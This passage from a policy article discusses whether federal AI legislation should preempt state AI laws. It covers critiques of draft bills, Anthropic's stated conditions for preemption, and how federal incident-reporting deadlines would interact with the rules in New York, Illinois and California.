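Bullock considers the June draft's most serious flaw to be that it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. The court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the state was using it to control how slaughterhouses treated animals, which was a matter for federal law. By the same reasoning, a child-safety law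 that a chatbot company could satisfy only by retraining its model might count as regulating development. The draft would also have stopped states from responding to new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029, although states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Bullock therefore thought the draft as written would do more harm than good, even though it had the best federal safety rules proposed at that point.

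In June, Anthropic said Congress should displace state law only if it enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only on the subjects those rules covered. It also said courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. The company's October draft bill arguably did not meet these conditions. It would have stopped states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, while giving the federal government a much narrower power to do so than the June framework had contemplated. The company has since promised to revise the draft.

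The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in force. To keep companies from having to report everything twice, ARI suggests that following a federal rule should satisfy a state rule if the federal one covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

If Congress required companies to report incidents within 15 days and federal law displaced state law, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would disappear. Under ARI's approach, a report filed under that federal rule would meet California's requirement but not those of the other two states, while a 48-hour federal deadline would be enough for all three. Similarly, the state laws already let California and New York accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting, and let Illinois accept federal rules in place of its whole act if they also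 require comparable audits.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said before signing SB 315 that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's will take effect on 1 January unless Congress passes a law to displace them in the next few weeks.
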